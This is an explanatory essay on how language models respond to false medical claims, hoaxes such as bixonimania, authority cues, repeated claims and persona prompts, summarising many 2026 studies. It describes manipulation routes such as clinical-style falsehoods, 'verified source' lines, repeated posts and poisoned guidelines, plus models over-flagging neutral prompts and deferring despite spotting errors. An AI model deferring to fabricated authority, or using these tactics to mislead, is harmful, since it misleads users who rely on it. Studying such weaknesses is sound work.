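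Text that contradicts a false claim seems to be a model's main protection against it. A search for a common medical myth returns pages that debunk it alongside pages that repeat it, but a search for a new word returns only what its inventor wrote. Nobody had published a page saying that bixonimania doesn't exist, because nobody had a reason to, so models lacked this protection against the hoax.

This explanation fits what happened after Nature's report, when several chatbots began to give corrected answers even though the preprints had contained the same admission for nearly two years. The new coverage probably caused the change, but the server also took the preprints down at about that time, and developers may have intervened as well.

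### False advice in hospital notes and forum posts

The bixonimania case is an anecdote. Smithsonian magazine and Scientific American don't report how many questions the team asked or how many answers mentioned the disease, and there was no comparison version of the papers in a plainer style. Mahmud Omar and colleagues ran a much larger and more systematic test, which *The Lancet Digital Health* published in 2026. They gave 20 language models more than 3.4 million prompts containing false medical claims. (The press release, Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, mentions nine models and over a million prompts, but the University of Nebraska Medical Center also gives the larger figures.)

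The claims came in three sets of texts. For the first, two physicians added one false recommendation to each of several real hospital discharge notes. One note advised a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. The second set was 140 posts from public forums that repeated common health myths, and the third was 300 short clinical scenarios written by physicians. Omar and colleagues asked the models whether each text contained anything medically wrong, which directed the models to look for errors.

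Science-Based Medicine reports that the models still accepted 32% of the false claims overall, 46% for the discharge notes and 9% for the forum posts. Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, concludes that how a claim is written influences these models more than whether it is correct.

The gap of 37 percentage points is large, but it doesn't measure the effect of format alone. The claims also differed between the two styles, according to the fuller account of the design in *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, although Science-Based Medicine describes them as the same. The forum posts included advice to insert garlic into the rectum, the sort of myth that other websites debunk. The false recommendations in the notes were new, fairly mild and surrounded by genuine clinical text, such as telling patients to dissolve a laxative in hot water to activate its ingredients.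 Like bixonimania, these recommendations had a professional format and no published rebuttals, and the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

When Omar and colleagues added a senior clinician's endorsement to the same claims, acceptance rose only from 32% to 35%. An endorsement in the question differs from a clinical format, but the small effect is a reason to doubt that writing style explains most of the gap. Settling this would require rewriting each false recommendation as a forum post and each forum myth as a line in a discharge note.

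A second problem is that the study recorded how often models accepted false claims, but not how often they rejected true ones. A model that called every forum post wrong would get a perfect score on the posts without knowing any medicine. Overcautious answers were common in the other half of the task, where models had to say whether a prompt contained a logical fallacy, and the rate of false alarms for neutral prompts reached 62%.

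Some trust in format is also reasonable. Suppose that 1% of the recommendations in real discharge notes are wrong, compared with 30% in forum posts, and that a particular claim has features that are ten times as common in false claims as in true ones (all invented figures). In a discharge note, the odds that the claim is false are 10 × 1 to 99, or a chance of about 9%. In a forum post, they are 10 × 30 to 70, or about 81%. A careful reader could therefore accept the claim in a discharge note and reject it in a forum post. Omar and colleagues put a false claim in every note, so they measured the harm from trusting the format when someone exploits that trust, but not the benefit on ordinary notes.

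GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims, while Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, accepted up to 64%. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% on average, and those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%. This pattern is consistent with knowledge of the subject being the best defence against a professional manner. It also suggests that the strongest models of late 2026, which are far more capable than GPT-4o, would do better, though the study does not cover them. Models with extra medical training often did worse than general ones, perhaps because they had learned to trust anything that looks like the clinical text they were trained on, which is nearly always right.

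The presence of a genuine source doesn't reliably protect a model either. *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* reports an experiment in which models had to pick out an authentic clinical guideline and chose an altered one about 41% of the time. They did worst when the altered version left out a warning about a drug. An omission leaves the style intact and adds no false statement to catch. Models designed to reason at length before answering chose the authentic guideline 71% of the time, compared with 57% for the others.

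### Researchers fell for it too

People often argue that the bixonimania case shows little about AI in particular, since human experts made the same mistake. The best evidence for this is the *Cureus* article *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, in which Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) examined 250 real patients with dark circles under their eyes. Those with severe cases spent an average of 6.6 hours a day in front of screens, compared with 3.1 hours for those with mild ones. Citing the second preprint, they wrote that bixonimania is "an emerging form" of the condition linked to blue light, a claim that happened to support their finding about screen time.

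Retraction Watch (2025) describes a similar lapse at the journal *Medicine*, which published a case report about a healthy man whose heart was supposedly in his abdomen. Critics believed that its images came from a satirical 2015 paper about a condition with the same name. The journal retracted the report and five other papers that shared authors with it.

People can also misjudge deceivers they meet in person. In Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet*, two Cambridge social scientists describe a public event where four people presented research and the audience voted on who was lying. The two honest researchers got the most votes for lying. One listener thought "galactic archaeology", a real field, had too good a name to exist. The audience put more trust in an actor playing a climate researcher and in a real researcher who had falsified her results. Checking her credentials would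 not have exposed her. The event had only four speakers, so it is weak evidence about people in general.

The comparison with human experts is fair but limited, because nobody knows how many people read the preprints and dismissed them. Osmanovic Thunström hopes that reviewers stopped other papers that cited the disease. As Smithsonian magazine points out, the people who cited the preprints had probably not read them, so their mistake was to trust a title or an abstract. A chatbot that received only the abstract would have made much the same mistake, while one that received the full text and still presented the disease as real would have made a worse one. The published answers don't show which of these happened.

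Models also use sources that contain human mistakes. The sentence in *Cureus* has no jokes, and a chatbot that retrieved the article would have found a serious statement by real dermatologists in a peer-reviewed journal. The only sign of a problem was in the reference list, where the cited title still ended in "r-BS design". Osmanovic Thunström believes that the article made chatbots treat the disease as more credible. This is plausible, particularly for chatbots that search the web, but showing it would require comparing their answers from before and after November 2024.

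## What models do when a source claims authority

Several experiments from 2026 hold a claim fixed and vary who makes it or how it looks, a comparison the bixonimania case lacked. Most of them test for authority bias, which means giving a source's standing more weight than it deserves as evidence.

### Wrong answers from students and physicians

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, gave 11 open-weight models multiple-choice questions from four collections covering algebra, law and medicine. Each question appeared once on its own and eight times with a line endorsing an answer, such as a statement that a professor thinks the answer is B. The endorsed answer was right in four of these versions and wrong in four, and the endorser held one of four ranks, which in medicine ran from a first-year student to a board-certified physician. The line never gave a reason, so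 only the rank could make one endorsement more persuasive than another.

Wrong endorsements generally did more harm when the endorser ranked higher. The clearest case is an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which correctly answered 54.3% of the medical exam questions in MedQA without help.

| Endorser | Accuracy when the endorsed answer is right | Accuracy when it is wrong | Change in entropy when it is wrong |
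|---|---|---|---|
| First-year student | 41.6% | 52.4% | +0.131 |
| Third-year student | 49.4% | 51.0% | +0.110 |
| Chief resident | 65.9% | 45.0% | +0.109 |
| Board-certified physician | 92.4% | 18.7% | −0.261 |

Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible answers:

entropy = −Σ p log p

It is zero when one answer gets all the probability, so a fall means the model has become more certain. Wrong endorsements from the three lower ranks made this model less certain, but a physician's made it more certain, even though it was then wrong four times out of five.

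The pattern has exceptions. Qwen2.5 14B scored 52.3% on the same questions without help and 70.4% when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer. The model may have avoided the student's choice, but its score also rose, to 58.5%, when the student endorsed the right answer, so the extra line must have had another effect too. On the algebra problems, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell about as much after a high-school student's wrong answer (21 points) as after a professor's (23 points).

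Mammen and colleagues also report that models trained to reason at length are about as susceptible as others. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers read each answer directly from the probabilities of the letters A to D, which gave the models no chance to write out their reasoning. Some of the models also scored little better than guessing even without an endorsement.

To look for the bias inside the models, the researchers wrote correct answers in the style of speakers of different ranks, without naming the speakers. One answer defines *mens rea* as "the requisite mental state" for an offense, and another starts "It's basically just a fancy way of saying". They then subtracted the models' average activations for the lowest-ranking style from those for the highest, which gave a vector much like Karvonen's skill vector for chess.

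Removing this vector from the models' activations made a physician's wrong endorsement less harmful, and accuracy on a second set of medical questions moved back towards its level without an endorsement. Adding the vector made low-ranking endorsers more persuasive. The models therefore seem to represent expert prose and an expert's title in partly the same way, so someone who can write like an expert may get some of the benefit of the title. The researchers don't report testing a random vector, which might also have made the models pay less attention to the endorsement.

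### When deference pays

DeepSeek-R1's behaviour looks bad in the column for wrong endorsements and excellent in the column for right ones. Which matters more depends on how often physicians are right. If p is that share, the model's accuracy with a physician's endorsement is:

accuracy = 92.4% × p + 18.7% × (1 − p)

This equals the unaided 54.3% when p is about 48%. If the model followed physicians who are right 90% of the time, it would score 85%, well above its unaided score. The calculation assumes that physicians' mistakes fall on the questions at random. Following first-year students would never help, since the model did worse after their endorsements whether they were right or wrong.

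But the model has no evidence that a physician wrote the line. Suppose pretenders write half of these endorsements and always pick a wrong answer. Then p falls to 45% and the model scores 52%, slightly worse than if it ignored all the endorsements. So the same habit can be sensible in a hospital's internal system but harmful on an open website.

The simulation account predicts this habit. When ordinary text says that a physician thinks the answer is B, what follows probably confirms B more often than it contradicts it. A first-year student's opinion is a weaker clue. A model trained to predict such text should therefore learn to give the physician's opinion more weight. It would learn to doubt a claim to be a physician only if the training text contained enough false claims and some way to recognise them.

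### "Verified" sources and self-described experts

Models can give up a correct answer when a wrong one is attributed to a "verified" source, even if the source is unnamed and nothing has been verified. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked eight models trivia questions, then repeated the questions each model had answered correctly, adding "According to the verified source, the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. Seven of the eight switched to the wrong answer on 45% to 88% of these questions. The eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, showed no increase in wrong answers.

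Among the five open-weight models, a hedged suggestion of the same wrong answer changed the fewest responses and the "verified" note changed the most. The models therefore responded to how authoritative the note sounded as well as to the extra mention of that answer.

The researchers also attributed the wrong answer to a user who claimed to be a domain expert. In most of the models, this had a smaller effect than the verified source. The two effects are partly separate inside the models. In Qwen3.5, removing the activation direction associated with sources lowered agreement with a wrong source by 69.6 percentage points and agreement with a wrong user by only 16.8. Removing the direction associated with users lowered agreement with a wrong source by 10.8 points and agreement with a wrong user by 41.6. Developers who train a model not to agree with users who are wrong therefore can't assume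 that it will also reject false documents, which matters for chatbots that search the web.

### Four colleagues who disagree

A model shown a one-line endorsement can examine only the endorser. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, instead supplied evidence that a careful reader could check. They gave six models a workplace messaging thread in which a senior colleague, an outside institution, an analyst and a third party reported conflicting estimates, for example of a company's customer retention. Each model had to give its own best estimate, and the researchers varied how the analyst presented their estimate.

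They measured the analyst's influence with the Source Preference Index:

index = (model's estimate − consensus) / (analyst's value − consensus)

The index measures how far the model's estimate moves from the consensus toward the analyst's value, as a fraction of the distance between them. The consensus is the average of the other sources' values. If the consensus is 40, the analyst's value is 60 and the model estimates 55, the index is 15/20, or 0.75. An index of 0 means the model followed the consensus, and 1 means it adopted the analyst's figure. Comparisons are clearest in threads where the analyst disagrees with everyone else.

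In those threads, describing a suitable method and giving valid statistics raised the index by 0.445 on average, compared with stating the figure alone. This much is reasonable, since an analyst who explains how they studied 2,400 accounts deserves more weight than one who just gives a number. A technical description of a method that didn't suit the task had little effect on the index.

The models did much worse at checking the statistics. One version of the analyst's message claims a retention rate of 75% with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. For a sample of 2,400, the margin should be about:

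1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) = 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points

A margin of 0.03 points would require about 8 million accounts. Yet across the three scenarios, impossible statistics increased the analyst's influence about 74% as much as valid ones did.

The next table shows the index for valid and impossible statistics, first with the ordinary instructions and then with a checklist. Models given the checklist had to compare precision with sample size, look for correlations that were too high and check that the method suited the study.

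| Model | Valid | Impossible | Valid, with checklist | Impossible, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.36 |

The checklist widened the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics in all six models, though it also made Opus and Sonnet trust the valid ones less. In GPT-5.4 the gap grew from 0.10 to 0.28, with hardly any loss of trust in valid statistics. Pradhan and Goley conclude that such instructions produce blanket scepticism rather than discernment, but their figures support a milder conclusion. The checklist is still an unrealistic remedy, because whoever writes it has to know in advance which errors to look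 for.

### Detecting an error and using it

The average of 74% combines three scenarios with rather different results. In the customer retention scenario, the impossible interval gave the analyst little or no more influence over Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 than a description of the method without statistics. These models apparently discounted the bad numbers.

In the marketing scenario, the analyst reports a p-value of 0.00003 from an experiment on 14 regions, half of which saw the advertisements. There are only 3,432 ways to choose 7 regions from 14, so a test that compares the actual choice with all the others can't give a p-value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. When asked to review this claim on its own, no model found the flaw more than 23% of the time. The claim therefore influences models in the thread mostly because they don't know enough to see the flaw.

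The public health scenario is the best evidence that models can defer to a source even when they are able to detect its error. The analyst reports a correlation of 0.97 between wastewater and clinical data, which is too high for such noisy measurements. Five of the six models identified this flaw at least 75% of the time when they reviewed the claim alone. Yet in the thread, all six gave the analyst more influence when the reported correlation was 0.97 than when it was a realistic 0.71.

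Some models wrote down their doubts and then deferred to the analyst anyway. Sonnet called an impossible interval suspicious, added "Something seems off", and then decided to give the analyst significant weight. In the retention threads, the models whose reasoning was visible questioned the statistic in 12% to 29% of cases, but still endorsed the analyst in about half to three-quarters of those cases.

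Two cues had almost no effect. Disclosing a conflict of interest changed the index by 0.018, and emphasising the senior colleague's position changed it by less than 0.001. But both manipulations were weak, so the experiment doesn't show that models ignore rank or real conflicts of interest. The seniority cue was a remark about an upcoming meeting with other partners, and it concerned the senior colleague, not the analyst. Some of the "conflicts" were closer to recommendations, such as the news that the analyst's model had predicted an earlier outbreak.

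### Governments, newspapers and repetition

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models on invented facts from invented sources, so the models could not rely on prior knowledge or a source's track record. It gave each model two tables that disagreed about one detail, such as a fictional person's profession, and measured how much the probability of each answer changed when it attributed the tables to different sources.

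Eleven of the models preferred government agencies and newspapers to named people and social media users, and the combined ranking put government first. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers. An academic title helped a named person only slightly, which seems to conflict with the physician's large effect on DeepSeek-R1. Relevance may explain the difference, since a board certificate is good evidence about a medical question but a doctorate in an unnamed subject is weak evidence about the budget of an invented event.

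Repetition reversed the ranking of sources. When the researchers showed a social media user's table twice and a government agency's table once, all the models preferred the social media user's answer.

| How the social media claim appears | Average shift in preference |
|---|---|
| Two tables, each from a different user | 33.9 points |
| Two tables from the same user | 30.0 points |
| One table naming two users | 6.2 points |

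The models responded strongly to a second copy of the table and only weakly to a second named source, although a second independent source should count for more than a repeated claim. Someone who falsely claims expertise could exploit this by posting the same text in several places. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped somewhat. Fine-tuning the small model Gemma 3 4B, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and kept most of the model's original preference for institutions.

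### A spiritual leader who talks physics

A source can also gain or lose credibility with a model depending on whether its vocabulary suits its role. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, asked six models to rate the credibility of meaningless but profound-sounding New-Age statements from 1 to 7. The speaker was a scientist half the time and a spiritual leader the other half. In an earlier study, people from 24 countries rated such statements 0.64 points higher on average when they came from the scientist. Each model answered both as itself and as a participant in that study, and the spiritual leader was rated higher in 10 of the 12 resulting comparisons.

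Guan then wrote equally meaningless statements in the vocabulary of physics. The spiritual leader's ratings fell in all 12 comparisons, by between 0.40 and 4.60 points, and the scientist now scored higher in 10. The scientist's own ratings never rose by more than 0.89 points, so most of the change came from the spiritual leader being marked down for using physics vocabulary.

Matching speakers to subjects is a good rule when there is something to know. It would favour a home inspector over a historian on damp walls, for example. In this study there was nothing to know, so a model that examined the content would have rated every statement low, whoever said it. Guan used only two statements of each kind, so the study shows that the reversal can happen but not how common it is.

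### News brands count and bylines don't

In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) found that vision-language models, which process images as well as text, do not defer to everything that looks authoritative. A named author or an official attribution did not help an article nearly as much as a famous newspaper did. They showed seven models screenshots of news articles and varied both the source cues and the quality of the evidence. Some versions cited named people and public records, while others relied on anonymous sources and sensational wording.

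The study's Source-Override Index divides the effect of a cue on the model's credibility judgement by the effect of the evidence, so a value above 1 means the cue mattered more than the evidence. The brand scored above 1 in five of the seven models and the web domain in four. A named author never scored above 0.55, and an authority cited in the text never above 0.16. These results count against the idea that models have a general bias towards credentials. They fit the idea that models rely on what they have learned about a source, because thousands of web pages discuss the BBC and almost none discuss an invented article's author.

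The reliance on brands may be less of a fault than the index suggests. The researchers' main question was "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?", and an outlet's name is a good basis for answering that. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model they examined most closely, ranked the study's eight outlets much as professional raters do (a rank correlation of 0.88), although it overrated the *Daily Mail*. When asked whether an article cited specific sources, the same model based its answer on the content and ignored the brand.

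Telling this model to judge by the evidence reduced the brand's advantage by 89%. But *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that simple prompts often failed to remove text models' preferences among sources, and that these preferences sometimes outweighed the content completely.

### Does a source's standing predict the truth?

In *AuthorityBench*, Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026) make the strongest case for deferring to authoritative sources. They collected 120 yes-or-no questions on subjects such as medicine and current affairs, with ten web pages for each. A model rated each page's authority from its web address alone, then answered the question using only the highest-rated pages. Using only the top-rated page, Qwen3 14B answered 92 of the 120 questions correctly, compared with 70 using all ten pages and 62 using the single page that seemed most relevant.

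Judging sources by their web addresses therefore helped more than judging pages by their content. The gain would probably be smaller on other questions, because the researchers chose subjects on which unreliable sites often mislead people and mixed prominent sites with obscure ones.

The other parts of the benchmark test whether models can perceive authority, but how they define authority is debatable. For web domains, Yao and colleagues use PageRank, a score based on links from other important pages. For basketball players, films and songs, they count the language editions of Wikipedia that have an article on each one. Both measures are closer to fame than to expertise, and the researchers acknowledge that a respected specialist blog can have a lower PageRank than a general news site.

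In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told them that a real news site had given a particular figure, and asked again. The 132 sites varied independently in popularity and in reliability, as measured by a composite of existing ratings. The models changed their answers by nearly the same amount for reliable and unreliable sites. Popularity influenced them about twice as much as reliability, though neither had much effect. Newer and larger models were no better at favoring reliable sites.

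(There is a partial excuse. A site's general reliability may say little about whether it copied a teacher-to-pupil ratio for Angola correctly.)

The models also failed to favour claims that would have improved their answers. Ashkinaze and colleagues define the improvement a claim offers as:

improvement = |first answer − truth| − |claim − truth|

Suppose the truth is 100 and a model first answers 80. Accepting a claim of 100 would reduce its error by 20, while accepting a claim of 200 would increase it by 80. A discerning model should move further towards the first claim, but the models moved about equally in both cases. Newer and larger models did better on this test.

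### Telling sound deference from bias

A wrong answer after an expert's endorsement could come from sound deference or from bias, so counting such answers can't tell them apart. A better test is whether the model's trust changes when it should. Suppose a physician is right 90% of the time and spreads the errors evenly over the other three answers. If the physician endorses B, the odds of A against B should change as follows:

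new odds = old odds × (0.1 / 3) / 0.9 = old odds / 27

(All these figures are invented.) A model that gave A 54% and B 15% should switch to B, because its odds in favour of A fall from 3.6 to about 0.13. A model that gave A 97% and B 1% should keep A, because its odds are still 3.6 in favour. If the source is a student who is right 40% of the time, the odds only halve, and both models should keep A. So a model can respond more strongly to higher ranks without being biased, but it is biased if it gives up answers it had good reason to be sure of. Researchers could test for this by comparing switches on questions where the model was nearly certain with switches where it was guessing.

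Trust should also depend on a source's track record. Guan tested this with two invented villagers who forecast river levels, one right in 18 weeks out of 20 and the other in 10. All six models trusted the better forecaster more on new forecasts, by 15.5 to 41.1 points out of 100. Five of them extended this trust to other natural causes, such as whether conditions in the goat pens had caused a fever, but hardly at all to explanations involving spirits. The models can evidently use a track record when the prompt contains one, but most of the other experiments supplied only a title or a type of source.

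A further experiment could test whether a model checks a credential when it can. Researchers would give the model a search tool and a physician's name, which the official register would list in only half the trials. The medical claims would be the same in both halves, and some would contain an error that the model can detect when it reviews the claim alone. A model with sound judgment would defer less when the register lacked the name or the claim contained an error. A model would show authority bias if it never checked the register, or if it found a problem and deferred just as much.

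## Telling a model that it is an expert

Users can claim expertise for the model as well as for a source. A persona prompt tells a model to answer as a certain kind of person, for example "You are an experienced cardiologist." Because this prompt contains no information about cardiology, under the simulation account it can help only by changing which kind of writer the model imitates. Praising the model's knowledge should therefore improve its answers only if text containing such praise tends to be followed by correct answers.

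### Jane, who has an IQ of 9000

Cleo Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023) applies this idea to different amounts of praise. In one sample prompt, Bob asks a question of Alice, a smart and honest assistant who sits in an Oxford library with an online encyclopedia. On the internet, a character described this way is more likely than most to answer correctly. Another prompt introduces Jane, who is perfectly honest and has an IQ of 9000 and a computer of unlimited power. No truthful writer describes a real person this way, so Jane is almost certainly fictional, and geniuses in bad films make stupid mistakes when the story requires it. Jane should therefore answer less accurately than Alice.

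Invented figures illustrate how large the effect could be. Suppose that clever characters answer correctly 90% of the time in factual text and 50% of the time in fiction. If 80% of descriptions like Alice's come from factual text, but only 5% of those like Jane's do, and the rest come from fiction, then clever characters described like Alice are right 82% of the time and those described like Jane are right 52% of the time.

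Adding a line that the story is "super-duper definitely 100% true" doesn't make Jane more believable. The line is part of the same text, so a model has to infer how reliable it is too, and honest writers seldom need to say such a thing.

Nardo gave an argument without measurements, and it applies most directly to base models. The usual prompt, "You are an expert", is much closer to Alice's description than to Jane's, so by Nardo's argument it should produce a modest gain. Experiments on post-trained models have often found no gain, or a loss.

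### Worse exam scores, more refusals

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested 12 persona prompts on six models. Eight of the personas were experts in areas such as mathematics, coding and writing, and four described a kind of behaviour, such as that of a safety monitor. Each came in three lengths. Accuracy on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with the shortest personas and 66.3% with the longest.

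They also used MT-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks whose answers another language model grades out of 10. Long expert personas lowered scores by 0.65 points in coding and 0.10 in mathematics, but raised them by 0.65 in extracting information from a text and 0.60 in science and engineering. Without a persona, Mistral 7B correctly calculated that two dice total at least 3 with a probability of 35/36. With a mathematics expert persona, it added 3 and 6 to get "9 outcomes" and reached a wrong answer. A writing persona, however, turned a plain request for feedback into a polished email with a subject line and numbered questions.

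On one benchmark, the safety monitor raised the share of harmful requests that a model refused from 53.2% to 70.9%. In another comparison, Hu and colleagues gave each model the persona matching each task category.

| Model | MMLU, no persona | MMLU, matched persona | Coding, no persona | Coding, matched persona | Refusals, no persona | Refusals, matched persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 7.40 | 6.75 | 60.3% | 67.3% |
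| Mistral 7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 9.00 | 7.35 | 85.5% | 87.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 8.30 | 7.15 | 52.9% | 62.0% |

Hu and colleagues explain the split by when a model learns each ability. It learns facts and much of its reasoning in pretraining, and can use them without any instruction. In post-training, it learns to adjust its tone, lay out a document, refuse harmful requests and follow a persona prompt. In their view, the prompt strengthens what the model learned in post-training but interferes with recalling facts. Longer personas generally increased both the losses and the gains, as did using a model with more training in following system prompts (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), which supports their explanation.

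Part of Llama's 22-point drop, which looks like the best evidence for this account, probably isn't a failure of recall. On the social science questions, Llama's accuracy fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Failing to recall some facts shouldn't make a model do worse than guessing, so Llama may have been answering in a form that the scoring didn't recognise.

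The gains are also less consistent than the account suggests. Mistral's grades fell in all eight MT-Bench categories, including writing and role-play, when it was given matching expert personas. The models in the study are all small by late-2026 standards.

A larger problem is that giving a model a role can make it worse at following instructions. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took tasks from real conversations in which a user had given a chatbot a role, and made a copy of each without the role. They added the same checkable demands to both versions, such as avoiding commas or writing exactly eight sentences. The role lowered strict compliance with these demands by 17 to 30 percentage points in all eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

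Compliance did not go up, as it should have if a persona strengthened everything that post-training teaches. But the two studies measured different things. Sounding professional can raise an email's score when a model grades it, but it doesn't affect a program that counts sentences. A persona seems to make a model better at the conventions of a role and worse at instructions unrelated to the role.

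### What an expert persona ought to do

Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, began by asking what effects a persona should have. They settled on three requirements:

- A relevant expert should do at least as well as the model does without a persona.
- Irrelevant details, such as a name, should make no difference.
- More relevant knowledge or education should go with better answers.

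They measured the first as:

expertise advantage = accuracy as an expert − accuracy with no persona

For irrelevant details, they used the lowest value of the same difference across a group of personas. They tested nine open-weight models on 27 tasks, with a total of 21,575 questions about facts, reasoning and mathematics.

Expert personas mostly met the first requirement, largely because they often didn't change accuracy significantly. Depending on the model and the type of expert, accuracy rose or showed no significant change on 78% to 100% of the tasks. Llama 3.1 70B did best when it played an expert in a fairly narrow field, improving on 37% of the tasks and getting significantly worse on none. Gemma 2 27B, playing experts in very narrow fields, got worse on 22% of the tasks, twice as many as it improved on.

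For the narrow experts, another language model read each question and wrote a persona to match, such as an expert in "properties of the ceiling function". That phrase indicates which piece of mathematics to use, so the gain may come from this hint, which a user's "You are an expert" lacks, and not from the claim of expertise. Personas that named only the subject of the whole task, such as mathematics, had a small positive average effect that wasn't statistically significant.

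Irrelevant details were surprisingly harmful. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried 12 names and six favourite colours, and accuracy dropped by almost 30 points in the worst case. The worst name or colour made a significant difference on 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model. Luck explains some of this. If each name had a 2.5% chance of producing a significant drop by accident, independently of the others, at least one of the 12 would do so on about 26% of tasks. But a regression across all models and tasks found that names and colours lowered accuracy on average, so the effect isn't only luck.

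Giving the persona more relevant attributes raised accuracy only slightly. The average gain was 0.7 percentage points for each step up in education, 0.8 for each step in specialisation, and 0.2 for each step closer to the right subject. On many tasks, a model told it was an expert in the wrong field did as well as one told it was an expert in the right field. This counts against a simple version of the simulation account, in which a model playing a historian should do worse at algebra than one playing a mathematician.

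### The best evidence that expert prompts help

The early evidence came from mathematics and logic puzzles. Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, told ChatGPT that it was an excellent maths teacher and let it reply in character before asking it any questions. Its accuracy on AQuA, a set of algebra problems with five options each, rose from 53.5% to 63.8%. Its accuracy at joining the last letters of several words rose from 23.8% to 84.2% when it played a teacher.

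Kong and colleagues think the role works by prompting ChatGPT to reason in steps. Without a role, it tended to answer the letter puzzle immediately, but when told it was a teacher, it went through the words one by one. Their coin-flipping task also supports this explanation. Accuracy rose from 55.2% to 89.4% when they told ChatGPT that it was the coin, which has no expertise to imitate. With a plain instruction to think step by step instead, accuracy was 98.8%.

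*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest recent claim for expert roles. It covers 20 models on seven benchmarks and reports gains of up to 44 percentage points. The table compares results on AQuA with those on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, for four of the models.

| Model | AQuA, question only | AQuA, "step by step" | AQuA, expert role | GSM8K, question only | GSM8K, "step by step" | GSM8K, expert role |
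|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80.3% | 67.7% | 82.7% | 86.8% | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 67.3% | 69.3% | 78.7% | 88.5% | 88.0% | 88.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 66.9% | 69.7% | 64.6% | 86.6% | 87.7% | 88.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 20.9% | 23.2% | 67.3% | 86.2% | 85.2% | 87.4% |

Gemma's rise from 23.2% to 67.3% on AQuA is doubtful evidence that it got better at algebra. Without a role, Gemma solved 86% of the arithmetic problems but did no better on algebra than random guessing among five options. Khan and colleagues used a program that searched each reply for a letter from A to E, so a change in the format of Gemma's replies alone could have changed its score.

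GPT-4o mini's gain of about 10 points is more believable. But a role could lower the score even on AQuA. GPT-4.1 scored 68.5% with a role it had picked for itself, about 12 points below its score with no role. On the arithmetic problems, expert roles made almost no difference to any of the four models.

*The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example from medicine. Five medical models decided whether patients should stay at home, see a doctor routinely or seek emergency care. They judged 1,466 emergency patients with a suspected stroke or a similar attack, and 201 routine cases. Telling a model that it was an emergency physician or nurse raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the emergency cases and lowered it by about 10 on the routine ones.

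The simulation account would predict this. Emergency staff see many patients who need urgent care, so a model that imitates them should recommend urgent care more often. This produces more right answers when most of the patients are seriously ill and more wrong ones when few are, even if the model is no better at identifying which patients are seriously ill. The persona helps because it gives the model accurate information about the setting. Words that only describe a temperament worked less reliably. In two of the models, a "cautious" emergency physician sent fewer patients to emergency care than a "bold" one.

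For open-ended questions, the benefit of an expert role depends on what the user wants. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 questions and Claude Haiku 4.5 grade the answers out of 5. A carefully chosen expert role raised the grade for depth from 3.64 to 3.92 but lowered the grade for clarity from 4.90 to 4.55. Accuracy hardly changed (4.05 and 4.01). Answers with a role were slightly better when users asked for advice, particularly in medicine and psychology, but answers without one were better for explaining concepts, such as how higher interest rates bring down inflation.

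Telling a model that it is an expert can add real depth to its answers. Ji and colleagues describe a request for computer code to detect sepsis in patients with brain and spinal cord injuries. Without a role, the model's answer described a generic prediction program. When the words "as a data scientist" were added, the answer included a warning that the large amounts of fluid doctors usually give for sepsis can be dangerous after a brain injury. The role brought out knowledge that must already have been in the model.

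### A preschooler who can't do square roots

A persona can also keep a model from giving a correct answer that it would otherwise give. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Isaac Kauvar examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku after telling it "You are a preschool student" and asking for the square root of 27. Claude replied that it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. It gave the correct answer, 3√3, when it had no persona or the persona of a graduate student.

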